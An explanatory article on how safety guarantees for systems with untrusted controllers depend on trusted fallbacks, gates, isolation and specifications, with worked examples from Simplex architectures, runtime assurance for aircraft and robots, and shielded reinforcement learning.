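# The trusted fallback assumption in AI safety guarantees

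## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to rest on a trusted component?

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it only with a stated small probability. Engineers have long wanted such guarantees for aircraft controllers and medical devices, and now want them for systems that contain AI. But the most capable part of such a system is usually the part that people understand least. Nobody can check a large neural network line by line against a description of what it should do. Testing alone is also impractical for establishing very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by observation would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

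Designers often argue that a system is safe while assuming little or nothing about its capable part, the *untrusted component*. They add a simpler part that catches its errors, and the safety argument then depends on that simpler part. It may be a backup controller, as in the Simplex architectures of control engineering, a filter that blocks a learning agent's dangerous actions, a weaker AI model that reviews a stronger one, or a human judge. Any part whose failure would break the argument is a *trusted component*.

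Guarantees of this kind hold the probability of harm to at most some small number ε (epsilon), provided their assumptions are true. For example, *Governed Individuation* (2026) proposes a way to keep a learning software agent within its permissions. Its main theorem bounds the chance that the agent ever exceeds them, however wrong the learned parts are. The theorem assumes that the learned parts have no write access to the permissions, the operator's signatures or the code that does the checking.

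### A sorting program that tolerates any sorter

Lui Sha illustrates the idea with a toy case in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer must sort a list correctly, and preferably quickly, and has two programs for the task. BubbleSort is slow, but simple enough that someone has formally verified it, meaning they have proved mathematically that it sorts every possible list. ComplexFastSort is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it.

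Sha's design uses both:

1. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so that neither can interfere with the other.
2. ComplexFastSort goes first. It can touch the list only through a small verified object called "permute", which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any.
3. A timer limits how long ComplexFastSort may take.
4. If it finishes in time, the permute object checks that the result is in order. This takes one pass through the list, comparing each item with the next.
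5. If the check succeeds, the system outputs the result. If the check fails or the time runs out, BubbleSort sorts the items instead.

The output is correct whatever ComplexFastSort does. If it finishes in time and the check succeeds, the list is sorted, because the permute object ensures that the list contains exactly the original items and the check has confirmed that they are in order. Otherwise, the list may be in any order, but it still contains exactly the original items, and BubbleSort sorts any list. Sha points out that the proof would still hold if a human did the fast sorting.

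The design is useful because checking that a list is sorted takes far less computation than sorting it. For a million items, the check needs 999,999 comparisons, while BubbleSort may need about 500 billion. The user gets nearly the full speed of ComplexFastSort when it works correctly, and loses only time if it fails.

The permute object is easy to overlook. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on an earlier article by Sha, gives a shorter version in which the fast program's output goes through BubbleSort, which needs little time on a list already in order. If the fast program dropped an item, that version, as the slides describe it, would return an ordered list with the item missing.

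So the proof asks nothing of ComplexFastSort, but it asks a good deal of everything else:

| Part | What has to hold | What a failure would do |
|---|---|---|
| BubbleSort | It sorts every list | A wrong answer replaces the rejected one |
| Permute object | It allows rearrangement only | Items change or vanish, and the order check misses it |
| Order check | Only ordered lists get through | A disordered list goes out |
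| Timer and switch | They stop a late sorter and start BubbleSort | No answer arrives |
| Virtual machines | ComplexFastSort cannot reach the other parts | It can overwrite BubbleSort or the check |
| Compiler, operating system, hardware, proof tool | The machine runs what the proof describes | The proof is about a different program |
| Definition of "in order" | It matches what the user wants | The list is in the wrong order, provably |

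Sha groups the obligations into three: protecting the simple part from the complex one, ensuring timeliness, and ensuring that the simple part works correctly under all the faults the designers assumed.

There is evidence that real failures are concentrated in the last two rows. One research team examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) and found 16 bugs. According to the abstract, which Jones (2017) posted to a system safety mailing list under the title *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs came from violated assumptions that the verified parts relied on. According to a further passage from the study, which Faria (2017) added in the same thread, the bugs were in the specifications, in the layer connecting verified code to the rest of the machine, and in auxiliary tools. The team spent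 more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

### Four roles that trust can fill

The parts in the table do four different jobs, and the same jobs recur in much larger systems.

BubbleSort is the *fallback*, meaning the program, controller, action or person that takes over when the system rejects the untrusted component's choice. A fallback has to be good enough by itself and ready in time.

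The order check and the timer form the *gate*, which decides whether a proposed result goes through. Engineers also call it a monitor, a shield or a decision module. A good gate is appealing because the safety argument attaches to the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace the component behind it without redoing the argument (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*).

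That works only if nothing bypasses the gate. *Isolation* prevents this, and in the sorting system the virtual machines and the permute object provide it. Security engineers call the general requirement complete mediation, meaning that every action that could have the protected effect must pass through one checkpoint. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) explains why observation cannot replace complete mediation. If an unobserved route exists, records of the normal route look the same whether the system is safe or something has bypassed the checkpoint.

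The fourth role belongs to the *specification*, the statement of what counts as safe, and the model of the world the designers used to write it. A specification for sorting takes one line, while one for an aircraft covers the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how they fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

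Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, measured how often this role fails in one setting. They studied systems in which a learned program decides who may open which file, behind a small verified shield that refuses every request on a hand-written deny list. Someone writes the list by turning the restrictions in the organisation's policy into rules. The researchers checked such rules for five public policies against everything each policy permits. Even among rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 50% to 70% would have refused some request that the policy allows. The rates were similar whether one of the researchers or a language model had written the rules. The errors arose mostly because a sentence such as "only managers may approve" applies to its own section of the policy, while a rule in another section may grant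 the same request. Without a check, the lists would have blocked 16% to 78% of all permitted access.

These errors were on the cautious side and reduced availability, not security. But the same paper also proves that the shield has no effect on an unsafe request missing from the list. Verifying the shield would reveal neither problem, because the shield does exactly what the list requires.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

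Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* uses a definition from the US National Security Agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Calling a component trusted in this sense is closer to a warning than to the compliment it would be in everyday speech. Anderson's example is an agency employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted, because the agency's security depends on such employees, but is not trustworthy.

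*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the distinction between trusted and trustworthy components to the 1970s and 1980s. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria defined a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware and software that enforce a system's security policy. In Gollmann's summary, trusted components "are those that can hurt you". Components were called trustworthy if they came with evidence that they would not. This differs slightly from Anderson's wording and suits safety arguments better, because people can examine the evidence that a component will not fail, even though they cannot observe that it never will.

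BubbleSort became trusted when Sha made it the fallback, but it became trustworthy only through verification. ComplexFastSort would be untrusted even if it were flawless, because nothing in the proof depends on it. A designer therefore wants as few trusted components as possible, all of them trustworthy. Gollmann complains that later usage blurred the two words. For example, programmers call code with many privileges "trusted code", and listeners take this to mean code they can rely on.

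The evidence usually goes in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts from a top claim, such as "this reactor will shut down when it should", and breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test result, a proof or an explicit assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety case should show both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. An aircraft maker might claim, with 95% confidence, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

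### Splitting the risk

The two judgements combine in a short calculation. Let "trust holds" mean that every trusted part does what the argument requires, and "trust fails" mean that at least one does not. Exactly one of these is true, so the laws of probability give

P(harm) = P(trust fails) × P(harm if trust fails) + P(trust holds) × P(harm if trust holds).

The guarantee covers only the last factor, which it limits to ε. Since P(trust holds) cannot exceed 1, the second product is at most ε, and

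P(harm) ≤ P(trust fails) × P(harm if trust fails) + ε.

Suppose a theorem gives ε = one in a million, trust has a 1% chance of failing, and harm follows in half of those cases. Failed trust then contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the risk. Adding ε brings the total to 0.005001, or about 0.5%, which is some 5,000 times the theorem's figure. Lowering ε to one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.5%, whereas halving the chance that trust fails would almost exactly halve it. For the trust assumption to add no more risk than the theorem does, its chance of failing would have to be at most two in a million.

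*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) splits risk in the same way for scientific reports on catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real figure is just over one in a million. An unknown flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower when the estimate is middling, but they point out that when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly any correction raises it because there is almost no room below.

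The 1% in the calculation is illustrative, but it does not look pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed arguments never lead to a retraction. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 safety experts to judge a safety function based on a nuclear case study. Three had serious doubts, and the others were only about 90% confident that it would fail less than once per hundred demands.

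The same authors also worked out the worst case, in which failure is certain if the claim is wrong. If an expert has doubt x about a claimed failure rate y, the probability of failure can be as high as x + y − xy. To support a requirement of one failure in 1,000 demands, an expert who claims one in 10,000 must be 99.91% sure of the claim. A requirement of one in 100,000 needs confidence above 99.999%, and the authors doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence or be believed if they did.

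Each additional trusted part adds doubt, because trust in it could be misplaced. If there is a 0.25% doubt about each of the fallback, the gate, the isolation and the specification, the combined doubt can reach 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider adding doubts this way too conservative for general use, because separate lines of evidence sometimes support one another, but they keep it for some steps of an argument.

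The quality of the untrusted component affects the remaining factor, P(harm if trust fails). A bug in BubbleSort does no damage as long as ComplexFastSort always gets the order right in time. So the risk depends on which untrusted sorter is running, even though the theorem holds for any of them.

### In what sense the assumption is hidden

The people who prove these guarantees mostly state their assumptions. Wan and colleagues number theirs, and *SecureClaw* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, includes a table of which guarantee fails if an attacker takes over each trusted component. The assumptions tend to get lost later, when someone repeats the conclusion without them. This can happen within a single document. Sha's diagram of the sorting program is captioned "Always Correct Sorting System", and the list of what engineers must still verify comes further down.

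Some assumptions are so basic that readers do not recognize them as assumptions. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a version of the widely used compression library zlib whose correctness proof was checked by the proof assistant Lean. The blogger tested the program on many unusual inputs and found a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. The flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the program runs. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the runtime was correct. A post from the Ethereum Foundation describes the benefit of formal verification more carefully, as reducing what people must trust to a short list that they can examine closely.

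The people who deploy a system can also miss the conditions in its safety case because few of them will read a very large document. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that evaluators add a short statement explaining why the system is supposed to be safe, in what environment, and under what conditions of use.

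## How does a Simplex architecture keep an unverified controller safe?

A *Simplex architecture* checks whether a simpler controller could still rescue the machine after it carries out a command from the unverified one. If so, the command goes ahead, even if it is wrong. If not, the simpler controller takes over. Sha uses this test because it is easier than judging whether the command is right, which nobody can do from a single command for most of those that steer an aircraft or drive a car.

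The *advanced controller* is the untrusted component, often a neural network and sometimes a person. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, a simple controller that engineers understand well. The *decision module* is the gate that switches between them.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind saved a pilot in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Onboard software was predicting the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and comparing that path with the terrain. When the two came too close, the software took control and flew the manoeuvre. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the student was the advanced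 controller, and the baseline controller was only that one manoeuvre.

### The switching rule

A decision module that waits for something unsafe to happen will usually act too late, because moving machines have inertia. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can save. The module therefore works with the *recoverable set*, the states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

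Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set precisely. Write f(s, a) for the state one time step after the machine takes action a in state s, and β(s) for the action the baseline controller would choose. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states for which

- R contains no unsafe state, and
- whenever s is in R, f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

The switching rule allows the advanced controller's action a only if f(s, a) is in R. Suppose the machine starts in R. At each step it takes either an approved action, which leads to a state in R because the module checked, or a baseline action, which leads to a state in R by the definition of R. So it never leaves R and never reaches an unsafe state, however the advanced controller chooses its actions.

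The module has to check the next state as well as the present one, since a single bad command could carry the machine out of R. It may reject a harmless action, which only reduces performance, but it must never approve an action that leads outside R, because that would invalidate the proof. Engineers can therefore replace R with any smaller set inside it, which helps because they can rarely compute R exactly.

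### How engineers find a recoverable set

One method uses a quantity that behaves like energy. Take a cart on a track that must keep both its position x and its velocity v between −1 and 1. Its baseline controller accelerates it by −x − v, which pushes it back towards the centre and slows it down. (Assume the motor can always supply that push.) For this system Hobbs and colleagues give the function

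V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Under the baseline controller x changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate −x − v. Differentiating V and substituting these rates gives

dV/dt = −0.2x² − 2v²,

which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. V therefore keeps falling until the cart settles there. Engineers call such a V a *Lyapunov function*. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the allowed square, and a cart in the ellipse cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. That proves the whole ellipse recoverable, and the decision module only has to evaluate one short formula.

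However, the ellipse leaves out some safe states. A cart standing still at x = 0.95 has V = 1.08, so the module would classify it as unrecoverable, although the baseline controller would bring it back safely. For complicated machines, this method can exclude a large share of the safe states, and finding a Lyapunov function at all may be hard.

*Reachability analysis* takes a group of starting states and computes a region certain to contain every state the machine could pass through under the baseline controller, given a stated range of disturbances. If the region avoids all unsafe states and ends inside a set already known to be safe, such as the ellipse, every starting state in the group is recoverable. Engineers can do this at the design stage, or the machine can do a version of it while running, as the F-16 system did by forecasting its own recovery. Forecasting works better for complex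 machines and changing surroundings, but any error in the forecast grows as the recovery gets longer.

Both methods need f, the model of how the machine moves.

### A valid proof on a wet road

Suppose a car's baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From speed v with deceleration a, the car stops within v²/(2a), so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a dry road, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 m. If the nearest obstacle is 30 m ahead, the state is recoverable and the decision module lets the advanced controller keep driving.

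Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop. Even if the baseline controller brakes at once, the car reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 30) = √160, or about 12.6 m/s. The proof was valid, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² does stop in 25 m, but its model of the road was wrong.

In practice the crash would be worse, because the module would not brake at 30 m. Using the dry-road figure, it would let the car continue until the gap was close to 25 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14.1 m/s. A decision module that interferes as little as possible uses up the margin that could have compensated for an error in the model.

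The designer could assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² everywhere. The car would then be safe on both roads, but with an obstacle 30 m ahead it could go no faster than 15.5 m/s, even on dry days when 21.9 m/s would be safe. Too much caution can also lead users to turn the safety system off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot indicated that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do this.

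One compromise is to prepare several recoverable sets and pick the right one for current conditions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled parcel-delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path, and how far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. At the design stage, they divided the possible curvatures into narrow bands and used reachability analysis to find a recoverable set for each, which took about 100 minutes per baseline controller. While the robot is driving, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and counts a state as recoverable only if it is recoverable in every band that the estimate overlaps. This takes an average of 0.03 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle.

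This gives a larger recoverable set than using a single set for all curvatures, but it makes the curvature estimate a trusted component, which must stay correct for as long as a recovery might last. The robot estimates curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Fitting many points smooths out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, which is the dangerous error. The researchers still used many points on the real robot because using few set off false alarms.

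The tests reversed the advanced controller's steering. The table gives the largest distance from the path for different look-ahead times, where the limit was 1 m. The idealised simulation used random paths, and the other tests used circular tracks.

| How far ahead the module predicts | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
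| 0.25 s | not run | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | not run | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not run | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The idealised simulation used the same equations of motion as the proof, and a one-step prediction was enough in all 4,000 runs, as expected from the theory. With the same setting, the real robot exceeded the limit by more than 10 m. Only the longest look-ahead worked in every configuration, and the researchers found it by trial and error. Jäger and colleagues say that including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the proof could replace this tuning. For now, keeping the real robot on its path depends partly on a theorem and partly on a safety margin that worked in the tests.

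### Protection, timeliness and fault tolerance

Sha gives the Boeing 777's flight control system as a practical example. By his account, it has two software controllers. The normal controller is new and complex, and flies the aircraft efficiently over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the secondary controller is stable. This is the same switching rule, with that range as the recoverable set.

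Trust in the secondary controller here is based on its simplicity and long service record. Both are real evidence, but the record comes from the 747 and applies to the 777 only as far as the adapted control laws suit the new aircraft.

A good baseline controller is not enough by itself. Sha requires engineers to verify three properties:

- *Protection*: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that does the switching.
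- *Timeliness*: the simple component runs within its time limits.
- *Fault tolerance*: the simple component works correctly despite every fault in the *fault model*, the list of faults that the designers decided to allow for.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) show what these properties require when the advanced controller is a neural network. They built two systems, one that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm and one that drives a rover along a corridor.

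For protection, the pendulum system uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The baseline controller and the safety monitor run in a second, trusted one, under a small operating system designed for precise timing. The Linux machine can reach the motor and the sensors only through the trusted machine.

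The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving almost no margin. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's latest output is fresh, and switches to the baseline controller if it is not.

The evidence for fault tolerance was weaker. As with the cart, the system uses an ellipse as the pendulum's recoverable set. The researchers sampled points on its edge, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no point from which the baseline controller failed. They acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also left out the one-step look-ahead, partly for lack of computing time and partly because the ellipse is much smaller than the true recoverable set. The omission made no difference in their experiments, but without the look-ahead the short proof above no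 longer applies, and the system depends on the margin between the ellipse and the true set.

The rover shows how easily a design can come to rely on the component it treats as untrusted. The rover slows and then stops as obstacles get closer, at distances that Nesti and colleagues set by experiment because its wheels slid on the smooth floor. They tested the front distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but chose shorter distances at the sides because the corridor was only two metres wide and longer ones would have caused constant false stops. They justified the shorter distances partly by noting that the neural network, the untrusted component, cannot command more than 1 m/s. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, the rover still finished the course, with the monitor limiting its speed near the walls, but they report only one such run.

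### Handing control back to the neural network

In early Simplex systems, the baseline controller kept control after a switch until someone manually re-enabled the advanced controller. If the baseline controller brakes a rover to a halt, this ends the mission. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, returns control automatically, either when a short simulation shows that the neural controller would not trigger another switch soon, or when the machine is far enough inside the recoverable set.

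It also retrains the neural controller while the baseline controller is driving. The neural controller keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation works out where each action would have led, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

In a simulated field of obstacles, a rover's neural controller drove alone from 1,000 starting points. Each run ended as soon as the controller proposed an unrecoverable action. That happened in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller with a different layout. A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller can only switch the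 pump off, because insulin already in the body can't be removed. A deliberately under-trained neural controller left the recoverable set in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

Engineers must still certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. The retraining and the rule for returning control need no such proof, because the module still checks every action. The system now needs its fallback less often. In the risk calculation for a guarantee, this lowers the chance of harm if trust fails but does not change the chance that trust fails.

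That number depends a good deal on how the network is trained behind the fallback. Phan and colleagues compared two methods of training controllers to balance a pendulum. When a controller proposed an unrecoverable action, one method substituted the baseline controller's action and trained on that, while the other trained on the unrecoverable action with a penalty. When tested without the fallback, controllers from the first method made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs, and those from the second made none. A network trained only on corrected actions may therefore have no failures while the fallback is active and still depend on it completely.

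### Dropping the verified baseline controller

For many machines nobody knows how to prove a baseline controller safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to. Their system checks particular plans while the machine is running. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
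2. The baseline controller adds further commands to make a complete plan, which should end in a situation the machine can safely stay in for good, such as standing still (where standing still is safe).
3. The decision module tests the whole plan against its model of the machine. If the plan is safe, it replaces the one in storage.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the test takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
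5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

If the stored plan is safe at the start, the module always has a safe plan, because it replaces the plan only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command runs. So the machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty.

The safety guarantee now requires trusting the test in step 3, the model behind that test, and the first stored plan, instead of the baseline controller. The test must correctly determine both that the plan is safe to follow and that the situation it ends in is safe indefinitely. The baseline controller now affects only usefulness. If it plans badly, the module rejects many good commands, but the safety theorem would hold even if the module rejected every command.

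Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, using collision-avoidance neural networks designed for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. The required separation was 1,500 feet. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen.

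Half a foot is enough if the model is exact, and these tests simulated the aircraft's flight with the same kind of simulation that the module used for its checks. The design can also allow for a range of disturbances, which the researchers tried with seven simulated robots, but someone has to choose that range. Black-Box Simplex would not help the car on the wet road. The plan would be to drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake, and it would pass because the module would test it with the dry-road figure.

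### Machine learning inside the trusted part

The switching rule also assumes that the decision module has accurate information about the machine's state. Phan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that reconstructing the state from incomplete observations is prone to error. On a road, the state includes other vehicles and obstacles, which are increasingly detected by neural networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the run-time safety layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. They warn that perception errors and sensor noise will carry over into the description of the scene that the rest of the system uses.

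A design called Perception Simplex deals with one such error, a missed obstacle. A simple detector runs alongside the neural driving system and uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its designers proved that it finds every obstacle of at least a certain height, which increases with distance. If the neural system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But the detector doesn't take lanes into account, so the safety layer may also stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

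*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) lets the safety layer take the lane boundaries from the neural system. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. In simulation, with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the older design finished 1 of 10 routes and the new one finished 7. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the neural system alone crashed in all 10 runs, and neither safety design crashed in any.

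Safety standards normally forbid this kind of borrowing. Bansal and colleagues prove that it leaves the original guarantee intact, but only because that guarantee already assumed that everything except obstacle detection works, including lane detection. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex design for cars has to assume will work.

The comparison seems weak. If the brakes fail, no safety layer can stop the car. If lane detection fails, the older safety layer can still stop it for an obstacle, while the new one may decide that the obstacle is in another lane. Their own formulas show the difference. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. Let p be the chance that the lane error alone causes a system failure, q the chance that an unguarded missed obstacle does, and r the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of a system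 failure is then

- p for the older design,
- p + qr − pqr for the new one, and
- p + q − pq with no safety layer.

The researchers call the added risk marginal, which is true if qr is small. If, for illustration, p = 0.1, q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the three results are 10%, 50.5% and 91%.

How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. The proof requires them to be independent, but only in the sense that neither uses the other's output. In the tested system, both are part of a single neural model that reads the same camera and lidar data, so whatever makes one fail could easily make the other fail too. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles throughout.

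## What does a shield for a learning agent take for granted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, observes the results, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It finds out which actions are bad by trying them, so it can cause serious damage, such as flooding a building, while it learns.

A *shield* is a gate between a learning agent and the world. During and after training, it blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a stated safety rule. It differs from Simplex mainly in where the fallback comes from. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute both the gate and the safe actions from a written rule and a rough model of the environment, rather than designing a baseline controller. An error in the rule or the model therefore affects both the gate and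 the fallback.

### A water tank as a game

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out.

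Building the shield takes six steps:

1. The designers write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "the level is always below 100". Any breach of the rule must become apparent after a finite number of steps.
2. Software turns the rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads each observation and action, keeps track of what matters (such as how long the valve has been open), and enters an error state if the rule is broken.
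3. The designers supply a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes how the water level can respond to each valve setting. It omits everything irrelevant to the rule, including the heater.
4. Software combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the abstraction permits, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the rule is broken. The tank's game has 602 states.
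5. Software finds the *winning region*, the states from which the system can avoid losing forever, however the environment plays. It discards every losing state, then every state in which each available action might lead to a discarded one, and repeats this until no more states drop out.
6. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The winning region is a recoverable set, but for the best possible behaviour instead of one particular controller.

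The result for the tank is easy to check by hand. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 6 litres flow in and none flow out. Starting from 93 litres, the level would reach 99, but starting from 94 it would reach 100 and break the rule. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

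Alshiekh and colleagues state that a shield depends only on the behaviour it monitors, the abstraction, and the specification, not on the details of the learning algorithm. They prove that if the abstraction is correct, no agent behind the shield can violate the specification. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and all observations so far.

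If the abstraction is wrong, the proof offers no protection. Suppose the water pressure rises and the open valve lets in 3 litres per second. The shield would still let the agent open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have received 102. The game counts any behaviour that the abstraction rules out as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. In the tank example, all such behaviour leads to a single "paradise state", from which every action wins. A shield built exactly this way would stop blocking actions once the tank's behaviour showed that the abstraction was wrong, so an engineer would do better to have that state trigger an alarm.

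The experiments did not test shields with imperfect observations. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shielded agent never broke the rules and scored as well as an unshielded one. In another test, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, which took two seconds to compute, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. A real car would have to get the information its shield needs from sensors, which are subject to the perception errors that also affect Simplex.

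A shield that corrects actions after the agent chooses them must also stay in place permanently, because the agent may come to depend on it, as Phan and colleagues found with Simplex.

The safety rule may change while the system is running. For a robot exploring an unfamiliar building, each new obstacle adds a place to avoid, and 20 possible obstacles give over a million combinations. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that computes one shield per obstacle in advance. As the robot discovers obstacles, the method keeps only the actions that the shields for those obstacles all allow, then removes any that could lead to a dead end. The simulated robot stayed safe in every test, and the method was up to five times faster than computing each new shield from scratch.

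The shield's designers must list every possible obstacle beforehand, the obstacles must not move, and disturbances must stay within a stated range. The shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as unsafe, because a newly discovered obstacle might be too close to avoid.

### Adding up the risk of each step

The tank has a simple abstraction, but a robot moves continuously, and its exact dynamics may be unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes a shield that learns a model of the motion while the agent trains. The model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The fallback is a *backup policy*, a simple rule for choosing actions, which someone must supply in advance.

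At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent's action went ahead and the backup policy then took over for a fixed number of steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region meant to contain the machine's true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within an *invariant set*, a set of states the machine never leaves under the backup policy. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

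The theorem that Goodall and Belardinelli prove limits the probability that the machine becomes unsafe within T steps to ε, provided that

- the backup policy keeps the machine in the invariant set despite disturbances and sensor noise, and every state in that set is safe,
- the machine starts in the invariant set, and
- the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to ε.

The proof follows the one for the Simplex switching rule, except that each approved action leaves a way back that works only with high probability. The machine can become unsafe only if at least one of these ways back fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of failure.

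This sum grows quickly. In one of the researchers' tests, the shield allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step for 1,000 steps, so the theorem guaranteed a 90% probability of safety. Over 10,000 steps, the same risk adds up to 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing, because every probability is at most 1. The parcel robot built by Jäger and colleagues makes 20 decisions per second and would reach 10,000 steps in just over eight minutes.

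Adding up the per-step risks overstates the total risk, because it counts a run with two failures twice. But if each step carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps would still be 63%. Keeping the total risk below 1% for a year at 20 decisions per second would require a per-step risk of about 1.6 in 100 billion.

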